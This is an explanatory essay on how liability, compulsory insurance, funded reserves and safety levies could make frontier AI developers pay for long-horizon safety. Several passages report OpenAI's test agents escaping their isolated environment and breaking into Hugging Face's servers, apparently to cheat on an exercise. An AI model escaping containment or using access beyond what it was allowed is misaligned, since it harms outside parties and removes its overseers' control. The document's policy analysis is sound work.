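# Compulsory insurance, funded reserves and levies as remedies for underinvestment in AI safety

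## Who pays when an AI system does harm, and what the proposals would change

Compulsory insurance, funded reserves and safety levies are three ways for a government to make AI developers pay in advance for harm their systems may do later. Many recent proposals concern frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Advocates think these companies spend too little on long-horizon safety, work to prevent harms that are rare, very large or years away rather than fix faults that today's customers notice. Other people would bear most of the damage from such a harm, and under current law the company responsible would have to pay for only part of it.

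### How a harm becomes a cost to a company

A company usually pays for harm only after someone brings a claim. The victim has to find out who caused the injury, go to court or threaten to, and prove the case under the rule that applies there. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The company pays out of its assets, and once those run out, victims are not fully compensated. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court would award. Liability for losses beyond its assets does not deter such a company, because it cannot lose more than it has.

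Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a financial reason to avoid doing harm, as the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) sets out in its first recital. A remedy can compensate victims without giving companies that reason. For example, a public fund might pay every victim promptly while the company that caused the harm pays nothing.

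A break-in in July 2026 shows how hard it can be for the victim of an AI system to recover damages. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, explains that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. The doctrine does not apply to an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Its best argument is that OpenAI should not have relaxed the safeguards,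 but testing a less constrained model has benefits, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

This was otherwise an easy case, since the defendant had identified itself and could afford to pay. But Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue, and instead asked OpenAI for full disclosure and $100 million worth of computing power for security research (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). In September a public interest law group did sue, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

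Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million over a false claim in AI-generated search results that a state attorney general was suing the installer. Wolf River put its lost sales for 2024 at $24 million, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). Google or its insurers might pay such a sum.

### How liability insurance works

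A company with liability insurance pays a regular premium, and in return the insurer pays claims against it, within the terms of the contract. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the company pays itself. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover.

Suppose a company has $6 million in assets and there is a 2 percent chance each year that one of its AI agents will do $30 million of damage to strangers. Without insurance, the company would lose its $6 million and the victims would bear the other $24 million. Containment that halves the chance of the accident would reduce total expected losses by $300,000 a year (1 percent of $30 million). The company's own expected losses would fall by only $60,000 a year (1 percent of $6 million), so it would turn down a containment system that costs $100,000 a year.

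Now suppose the law requires a policy with a $1 million deductible and a $20 million limit. After an accident, the company pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $20 million, and the company puts its last $5 million towards the rest. The victims collect $26 million and lose $4 million. Before the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium is $400,000 a year, or 2 percent of $20 million. Halving the risk saves the company $200,000 a year in premiums and an average of $60,000 a year in its own payments to victims. Containment is therefore worth $260,000 a year to the company, and it buys the system.

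The result depends on a risk-priced premium, which falls when the payer becomes safer. With a flat premium of $400,000, containment would again be worth $60,000 to the company, and the company would take less care to prevent smaller accidents. A $5 million accident that would have cost it $5 million without the policy now costs it the $1 million deductible. This weakening of a party's care once someone else will bear its losses is called moral hazard. Insurers fight it with deductibles, inspections and conditions of cover, and they can refuse to insure a careless applicant. In Trout's model (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025), whether insurance makes an industry safer depends on whether those efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates.

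An exclusion for the acts of AI agents would defeat the arrangement, because the insurer would owe nothing and the victims would again collect $6 million. Such exclusions are spreading. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026, according to an October report in the Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Coverage limits are also low. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. Those insurers sell cover, so their estimates deserve some caution, but the gap would remain wide even if the estimates were ten times too high.

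### Three remedies

Compulsory insurance requires a developer to hold a policy of a certain size in order to operate. A funded reserve is money that a developer sets aside for a future cost and cannot freely spend. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund a stated purpose, in this case safety research.

| Remedy | Who holds the money before any harm? | Does the charge fall when the developer becomes safer? |
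|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, which pools the premiums of its policyholders | Yes, if the premium is risk-priced |
| Funded reserve | A trustee, or the developer in a restricted account | Only if the regulator ties the required sum to risk |
| Safety levy | A public body or industry fund, which spends it on research | Usually not, if the charge depends on revenue or computing power |

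A reserve gives the developer some reason to take care even when the required sum is fixed, because the money is still its own and it may get back whatever it doesn't need. But a reserve ties up far more cash than insurance. The company in the example could buy $20 million of cover for $400,000 a year, while a reserve offering victims the same protection would need the full $20 million on the first day. A research levy doesn't compensate victims, but it can fund safety research even if no developer changes its own behaviour.

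Some arrangements sit between these types. A captive is an insurer owned by the firm it insures, so the money stays within the corporate group, much as it would in a reserve. A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If frontier developers formed one, each would help pay for the others' accidents and so would have a reason to watch how the others behave.

### How the idea developed

*Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) describes an early version that Curtis Karnow proposed in 1996. Under his "Turing Registry", developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose with its intelligence. Lior doubts that any insurer could spread its risk across such varied programs. The premium would also depend mostly on capability, so a developer would get little discount for making an equally capable system safer.

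Two decades later, in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider making the producers or owners of some robots insure them, as car owners already must. A fund would pay for damage that no policy covered. Contributors might pay once, when a robot went on the market, or periodically during its life, and might get limited liability in exchange. A producer that has paid a single fee and capped its liability has little financial reason to improve the robot afterwards, so that combination favours compensation over deterrence. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138. On the same day, the trade body Insurance Europe objected to the idea of a blanket compulsory scheme, as EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) records.

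The 2020 resolution was more specific and passed more easily, by 626 votes to 25, according to the European Parliament. Its draft regulation would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. It would also cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. Victims of a single operation would share the capped amount, so a hundred people injured together would receive at most €20,000 each on average. Parliament rejected a taxpayer-funded EU compensation scheme, though it encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional mass harms. Its members had ordinary accidents in mind and worried that high premiums would obstruct innovation. Both resolutions were non-binding requests to the Commission. Faure and Li (2022) noted that none of the EU's many proposals on AI liability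 had official status yet.

Lior's article put more weight on how insurers can influence conduct. Courts have to wait for a lawsuit, whereas an insurer profits by preventing accidents and can turn a vague legal standard into plain rules for its customers. Lior does not support a comprehensive mandate and expects most businesses to buy cover anyway, for fear of strict liability. But Lior concedes in a footnote that companies such as Google, Apple and Facebook may find it cheaper to carry the risk themselves. This exception matters here because several frontier developers are companies of that kind. Lior also reviews a proposal by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin for a fund to compensate people injured by self-driving cars. Manufacturers would finance it through charges once such cars made up a quarter of registered vehicles.

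In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) observed that earlier research on AI liability, apart from Weil's, had largely ignored catastrophes. He proposed capped strict liability with compulsory insurance, on the precedent of nuclear power. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argued that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that compensation would not be feasible. The prospect of owing damages that no one could collect deters nobody, so Weil would let courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) also calls for insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy might still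 deploy its model if investors gave it enough spare capital to bear the risk, an arrangement close to a funded reserve.

The two disagree about the cap. Weil thinks it leaves the public bearing the tail risk of very unlikely events with extreme losses, which are the ones developers most need to think about. Trout points out that insolvency already caps a company's liability. A legal cap far above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to that level, would make it answer for more than it does now.

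Both lines of work continue. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would again combine strict liability, insurance requirements and punitive damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk to investors, and a mutual insurer for frontier developers. Part of the case for insurance comes from people with a commercial interest in it. For example, Dattani and Kvist, who wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Trout, are founders of a company that develops standards and risk models for AI insurers, and Trout was consulting for it.

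### The argument in five premises

The case for making developers pay in advance, as a way to get more safety work out of them, comes down to five premises:

1. Frontier developers underinvest in long-horizon safety. They spend less than the level at which one more dollar would avert just one dollar of expected harm to everyone.
2. They do so because they escape part of the cost of the harm.
3. A compulsory payment would return that cost to them.
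4. Insurers or regulators can set the payment so that it tracks risk.
5. Developers would respond with more long-horizon safety work, rather than with legal defence or relabelled spending.

Compulsory insurance needs all five, while a research levy needs the first and a collector that can identify research worth funding, but not most of the other four.

The second premise gives only one possible cause of underinvestment. Trout also blames spillovers (benefits from one company's research to others who did not pay for it), the race for market share and overconfident founders. An insurer may well correct overconfidence, since its own money is at stake. It can do much less about spillovers, for which Weil recommends prizes, subsidies and direct public investment.

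Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* disputes the third premise on the grounds that insurance, bonds, capital rules and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. No one could after an existential catastrophe, so the article concludes that only regulation in advance will work. The objection is plainly right about compensation but weaker against deterrence, because a premium costs the developer money before any disaster happens. Yet an insurer has no reason to charge for losses it would never have to pay, so a premium cannot reflect harm above the policy limit. The $4 million that the victims lose in the example above is a small case of the same problem.

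The fourth premise requires a measure of risk that nobody yet has. A carbon tax is workable because it is fairly clear how much one more tonne adds to climate damage. Weil accepts that the risk added by an AI laboratory's actions is not as clear, and so prefers liability to a tax. Weil adds, correctly, that every policy on AI risk, including subsidies and safety rules, depends on at least an implicit estimate of the risk's size. An insurer, however, has to make its estimate explicit to set a price.

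Even a well-priced charge could lead companies to invest in the wrong kind of safety. Weil concedes that the cheapest measures against small accidents may do little about uninsurable ones. The discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the punitive damages proposal, includes a sharper worry that companies might work hard to eliminate the minor failures that warn of worse to come, while leaving the underlying danger in place. Trout reports that critics of regulation by insurance have also found insurers who encouraged their customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. And if a developer gets credit for what it spends on safety, it can relabel work it already does. A filter that keeps a chatbot from insulting customers could be counted as safety work, although it has no bearing on whether the next model helps someone build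 a biological weapon.

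## What underinvestment in long-horizon safety means, and the evidence for it

Whether a company spends too little on safety depends on what its next dollar would achieve, so the size of its safety budget is not enough to determine this. A company may spend billions and still pass up cheap ways to avoid a disaster, and spending nothing may be right if no safety measure it could buy would work.

Let x be a company's yearly spending on safety, and let H(x) be the expected harm to everyone, inside and outside the company, at that level of spending. The efficient level minimizes the total, x + H(x). At that level, one more dollar of spending averts one dollar of expected harm, or −H′(x) = 1. A company underinvests if it spends less than this and wastes money if it spends more. The containment system in the earlier example would have averted $300,000 of expected harm for $100,000, so the company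 that refused it was underinvesting.

If the company expects to bear only a share q of the harm, it minimizes x + qH(x) and stops spending where −H′(x) = 1/q. A company that expects to bear a fifth of the harm therefore turns down every measure that averts less than $5 of harm per dollar. How far its spending falls below the efficient amount depends on how quickly returns diminish. If doubling the spending always halves the expected harm, this company spends about 45 percent of the efficient amount.

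### Care, scale and research

A company decides how carefully to carry out an activity, how much of it to do, and how much to spend on finding safer methods. In Trout's driving example, care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and scale is how many miles they drive. For a frontier developer, care includes testing a model before release and isolating agents from the internet during tests. Scale includes how many agents it runs and whether it trains a more capable model at all.

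A developer can get one of these decisions right and another wrong. It might supervise each agent properly but run ten times too many, and a court that asked only whether it had been careless would find no fault. Research is different because the developer pays for it upfront, and pays the same whether the new method protects one model or a hundred. Trout concludes from the economic literature that more competition can therefore reduce safety research. Each competitor sells less, so it has less output over which to recover the cost.

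### Five causes

We can test each of the five causes below by imagining that only that cause is removed and asking whether the company would then spend more on long-horizon safety.

| Cause | Would the company spend more if… | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | it had to pay for all the harm it did? | Liability for the full harm, or a charge equal to it |
| Losses capped by the company's assets | it had enough money to pay any judgment? | Compulsory cover or more capital |
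| Research spillovers | it earned something whenever a rival used its results? | Joint or public funding |
| The race for market share | it knew that its rivals would slow down too? | A rule that binds all of them |
| Short horizons and overconfidence | its leaders had to answer for losses ten years away, and used an outsider's estimate of the risk? | A charge that falls due now, set by someone independent |

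Harm to outsiders is the textbook case of underinvestment in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without consent, the price of the system doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. Suing is difficult because several parties may share responsibility: the model's developer, the builder of the application, the business that deployed it and the user.

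Limited assets are more of a problem for start-ups than for Google or Microsoft. In earlier work, Trout treated limited assets as the main reason companies take too little care, but he later concluded, to his surprise, that other causes probably matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

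Spillovers would remain even if every developer paid for all the harm it caused. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would avert $4 million of expected harm at each of five developers. The project is worth $20 million in total, but no developer would fund it alone. Trout expects large spillovers from safety research because its results are mostly ideas, which rivals can copy. Developers have worked a lot on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and also makes it a better product. They have less reason to look for entirely new designs with provable safety guarantees, because these would take scientific breakthroughs that rivals could also use.

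A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice between caution and keeping up with other countries, so a rule in one country would remove only part of the pressure to release models early. Start-ups that operate at a loss may feel this pressure most, since their investors can leave if growth stalls.

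Short horizons and overconfidence both lead a company to give distant losses too little weight, but they need different remedies. Managers often stay for only a few years and investors watch quarterly results, so few people at the company expect to answer for an accident ten years away. Overconfident leaders may be patient but think the accident won't happen, and competition can favour them. Trout compares the race to develop AI to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Likewise, the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them makes a disastrous mistake, even if they all mean well.

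Only the first two causes let a company avoid paying for the harm it causes. Removing them may change little while another cause remains. For example, a developer that would have to pay in full for an accident in 2040 may still ignore the risk if none of its current leaders expects to still be there.

### Why customers pay for reliability

Customers give developers a reason to do some kinds of safety work. A business loses money when its AI model invents facts, so it will pay more for a model that does so less often. It can also compare models, because testers publish error rates and reviewers complain about bad code. Trout expects a developer that solved the problem of invented facts to gain a large advantage.

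A customer cannot, however, tell which of two models is more likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and would bear very little of the harm. Suppose an attack would cost the world $1 trillion and one customer $100,000. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of an attack by one in a thousand is worth $1 billion a year to the world and $100 a year to that customer. The customer would get nearly all of this benefit even if it left others to pay for the safeguard.

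Some very large losses fall on customers. If a coding agent introduced a fault that shut down a major technology platform, the platform's owner would suffer first, so it has good reason to pay for protection. The market therefore neglects tail risk most where the victims are outsiders and the danger is hard to observe.

### A model in which the market raises safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far customers' demand can lead an AI provider to invest in safety. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms that build it into their products, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

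The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, may add its own safety training, and competes for travellers. An agency's cost per sale is a + b/nᵝ, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is the avoidable cost of accidents before any extra training, and β is the rate at which training reduces that cost. More data always lowers the cost, but by less and less. The provider has a reason to invest even though it isn't liable, because an agency will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

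Competition usually leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, which benefits that agency but not the group. Their investment even exceeds the level that maximises profits and travellers' benefits combined when γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their products are. This requires at least three agencies at γ = 0.8 and at least eight at γ = 0.5.

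The provider, however, may invest too little, because its training makes every agency safer but bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each agency, it gets half the gain, and its investment can fall by more than half as a result. When the agencies also do some training and the provider's data carries over only moderately well to their tasks (a transfer parameter of 0.5), the provider supplies about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. In the model, subsidies and higher fines for accidents both raise total safety training. A very strict minimum standard could drive the provider out of the market.

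These results cover only everyday faults, since Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. His main measure of welfare counts profits and the benefits of the products but leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents and any harm to outsiders. An agency that invests "too much" by this measure may still invest too little once everyone's losses are counted. The mechanism also depends on accidents being common enough to reduce an agency's sales, and on danger falling steadily as training data grows. The main model has a single provider, so it cannot represent a race between frontier developers.

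### Expert opinion and figures on spending

Nobody has measured how much harm the last dollar of long-horizon safety spending averts, so the evidence for underinvestment is indirect. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may" leave companies with too little incentive to reduce risk. More than 100 experts gave guidance on their work, and reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on it. This is good evidence that informed people find the causes of underinvestment plausible, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

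Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023 they asked 1,329 of them how much priority safety research should have. About 70 percent answered "more" or "much more" than it had then. Only some respondents saw a wording that gave biased decisions by AI as an example of a safety problem. Trout points out that the share was about 70 percent with either wording, but fewer people chose "much more" when the examples included bias. He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected, but a shift in emphasis between two wordings is weak evidence for that.

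An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68 percent of AI researchers wanted safety to have more priority, compared with 47 percent in 2016, though the two surveys defined safety differently. Each survey asked whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time, so a share that stays near 70 percent suggests that the growth of the field has not satisfied most researchers. But the researchers weren't weighing costs against benefits or saying who should pay, and they may favour more research of most kinds. The latest answers are also three years old.

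Figures on what companies spend are worse. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue, but the total does not separate out long-horizon safety. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measured the safety share of companies' publications. The paper warns that this measurement is accurate but has a dubious connection to what matters. If a company published its safety work freely but kept its most valuable commercial research secret, safety's share of its papers would overstate safety's share of its spending.

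The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, concludes that work on responsible AI, which includes privacy and other legal concerns as well as disaster prevention, is not keeping pace with deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover areas such as risk assessment and governance, so they don't show how much each company spends, but they suggest that companies selling similar products can treat safety very differently. Lack of money probably doesn't explain xAI's grade, since Trout considered it better able than most start-ups to pay a $20 billion judgment because of Musk's wealth and the company's stock of chips.

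The most direct evidence about long-horizon work is anecdotal. Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Such reports show that developers can put other priorities ahead of this work, but a company could close a team and still spend the efficient amount on long-horizon safety elsewhere.

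### What society should spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the efficient level directly. He supposes that AI brings a single risk of extinction at the end of a dangerous period, ten years long in the main case. A typical person can consume less during that period and spend the money on lowering the risk. In the baseline this person is selfish and puts no value on future generations. The best level of spending satisfies

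s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The risk itself is δ, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so society should spend nearly 2 percent of its income.

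Those inputs were meant as lower bounds. In Jones's full model, spending has diminishing returns. He assumes a 1 percent risk, of which spending could remove at most half, and supposes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best policy would be to spend 29.5 percent a year. The assumed risk is lower than the median estimate of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question.

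The weak point in Jones's analysis is that he has to assume how effective safety work is. By the same marginal condition, spending nothing is best if the first dollar averts less than a dollar of expected loss. In his main case, it averts about $3. If safety work were five times less effective, the first dollar would avert only 60 cents, so the best spending would be zero. The same would be true if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

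Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Even so, a cautious planner would spend something, because nobody knows which run is closest to the truth, and across Jones's ranges the first dollar averts well over a dollar of loss on average.

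One percent of American GDP is close to $300 billion a year. In 2025 Trout put the AI industry's entire spending on research and development at tens of billions a year, so spending on safety was far below 1% of GDP. If Jones's assumptions are even roughly right, society spends much too little. However, a young research field probably could not put hundreds of billions to good use straight away. Jones also takes the development of AI as given, so he does not consider the option of doing less of it. And his calculation is for society as a whole, so we cannot use it to determine which of the five causes is holding companies back.

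### Whether companies would avoid disaster anyway

A developer that caused a catastrophe would lose far more than the damages, because its owners would also lose all its future profits, which make up much of the value of a fast-growing AI company. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which fear of this loss can lead a company to take more care than is efficient, if accidents are the most likely way for it to go bankrupt.

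The leaders of these companies also say that they take the danger seriously. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts. Their conduct partly supports this. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing severe risks. Several developers also added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Customers had little reason to pay for those safeguards, so the developers must have had some motive other than sales.

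This evidence shows that developers spend something on tail risk, but they could still spend far less than the efficient amount. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company that is more likely to fail because of poor profits takes even less care than its limited assets would predict. Trout thinks this describes many AI start-ups, which have more to fear from falling behind than from a rare accident. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could delay a release for more tests. The tests would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, which protects $100 million of the company's expected value. But the delay would add one percentage point to the chance that a rival drives it out of business, at an expected cost of $1 billion, so the developer releases the model without the tests. If the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of harm, the tests would have averted $2 billion of expected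 harm, twice what the delay would have cost the company.

Fear for one's own life is a stronger motive, but it has a similar limit. By Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to one American and $34 trillion to all Americans. A chief executive who thought only of personal survival would count one life out of hundreds of millions. Slowing down their own company would also remove only part of the danger if rivals did not slow down too.

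Reputation can give a whole industry a reason to be careful, because the public may not distinguish a careless company from the rest. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. But when companies share a reputation, each can leave the others to protect it. American reactor owners had as much to lose from one another's mistakes before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as they did after it, yet they set up an effective body to police one another only after the accident.

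## How much of the harm a developer would have to pay for

Two of the five causes of underinvestment, harm to outsiders and limited assets, let a developer avoid part of the cost of an accident. How much it avoids depends on the courts and on its finances.

### The expected bill

On average, a possible harm costs a developer this much each year:

p × L × min(D, A)

p is the chance that the harm happens in a given year, L is the chance that a court then holds the developer liable, D is the damages the court would award, and A is the developer's assets. The last term, the smaller of D and A, comes from the economist Steven Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem, in which a company ignores any damages beyond what it owns.

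Suppose a frontier developer has $30 billion in assets, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that one of its models does $100 billion of harm to outsiders. Safety work costing $300 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. This would avert $500 million of expected harm a year (0.5 percent of $100 billion), so the work is worth doing. But even if the developer were sure to be held liable, it could lose only its $30 billion, so the work would reduce its expected losses by just $150 million a year. If courts would hold it liable half the time, the reduction would be $75 million. Both amounts are less than the work costs, so the developer would choose not to do it.

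| Chance of being held liable | Developer's assets | Yearly value of the work to the developer | Would it pay $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $30 billion | $75 million | No |
| 100 percent | $30 billion | $150 million | No |
| 50 percent | $100 billion or more | $250 million | No |
| 100 percent | $60 billion | $300 million | It breaks even |
| 100 percent | $100 billion or more | $500 million | Yes |

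The two factors multiply, so fixing one of them may not be enough. If courts hold the developer liable only half the time, it will refuse the work in the example however rich or well insured it is. If it has only $30 billion, it will refuse even when liability is certain. If both are true, it bears 15 percent of the expected harm and turns down any measure that averts less than $6.67 of harm per dollar spent, well above the $1.67 that the work averts.

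Limited assets do even more to discourage measures that make an accident less harmful. An emergency shutdown system that halved the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, without making the accident less likely, would also be worth $500 million a year to society. It would be worth nothing to this developer, which would lose its $30 billion either way.

The formula counts only damages. As Trout points out, models of this kind leave out future profits and anything a company's leaders value besides money.

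### What a court would ask about the developer's conduct

Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence is the only route to damages clearly open under current American law. A victim must show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a developer tunes its model in the standard way and tests it before release, a court is unlikely to hold it liable when someone bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably avoid liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

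Courts also look at a narrow range of decisions in negligence cases. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the car needed to be so large. Weil expects the same in AI cases. A court might examine how a developer tested its model, but would probably not ask whether the model should have been trained at all. Negligence liability therefore encourages developers to take care but does very little to limit the scale of what they build.

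In principle, a negligence rule can still give a company with limited assets a stronger incentive than strict liability. Suppose courts treated the $300 million of safety work as part of reasonable care. A developer that skipped it would face an expected bill of $300 million a year (1 percent of $30 billion), while one that did it would owe nothing even if the accident happened. The work would save the developer $300 million, just enough to cover its cost. Under strict liability it would save only $150 million, because the developer would still pay for accidents the work didn't prevent.

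This advantage disappears if the court does not know which precautions to demand. Long-horizon safety work is often new research, and a court can hardly call a company careless for not using a method that nobody has established. Negligence also does not reward a developer for going beyond the standard. Anthropic once proposed to California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to the disaster. Weil objects that the best practices may not be good enough, and that the responsible choice may then be not to release the model.

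Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide what reasonable care was. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which can hurt strangers however careful the person is. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. So does Porcaro (2026). In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, he argues that some of the risk to digital infrastructure cannot be removed. His main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to trace to its own agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne also asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

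No American court has settled the question for AI agents, but the break-in may already have made negligence easier to prove. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that OpenAI, if sued, could point to the lack of precedent, but that later defendants could not (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Showing that a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". This helps the victims of the next escape from a test environment more than the victims of a new kind of disaster, which is largely what long-horizon safety tries to prevent.

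Strict liability might also slow down useful work. Weil replies that if the benefits of a new model outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for both. That is true only to the extent that the developer can charge for the benefits. A model that helps researchers find a drug also helps patients who pay the developer nothing. A developer that had to pay for every harm but earned only part of the benefit could do too little useful work.

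### Causation and misuse by other people

Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the model caused the harm. Speakers at an October 2026 panel for the Congressional Internet Caucus said that liability is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong or when several parties have modified an open model (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Weil adds cases that no court could handle. No particular person could sue over AI-generated misinformation in an election. And if a developer published research that led its rivals to rush out a dangerous product, the product's victims could not plausibly sue that developer.

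Courts are already considering whether a developer is liable when someone misuses its model. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and victims' families are suing OpenAI over the part they say its chatbot played. In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss their amended suits, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). A biological attack carried out with a model's help would raise a similar question on a far larger scale, because the harm would again depend on a person's decision to attack.

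These obstacles compound. Suppose a claimant has an 80 percent chance of tracing the harm to the model, the same chance of proving carelessness, and the same chance of overcoming the argument that the user was to blame. If the chances are independent, the claim succeeds about half the time. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness and raise the chance to 64 percent. For the developer with $30 billion, the safety work would then be worth $96 million a year, less than a third of its cost.

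A developer might also move abroad to escape a strict rule. Weil points out that the developer would still be liable for harm it caused in countries with such a rule, but that victims might struggle to collect if it kept few assets there.

### A strict liability bill and a liability shield

Two American bills would have opposite effects on how likely developers are to be held liable. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state bill that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Harm would count as catastrophic if at least 100 people died, at least 500 were seriously injured, property damage exceeded $1 billion or critical infrastructure was significantly disrupted. Deaths, injuries and property damage could be added up over 12 months,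 so a series of small accidents could qualify together.

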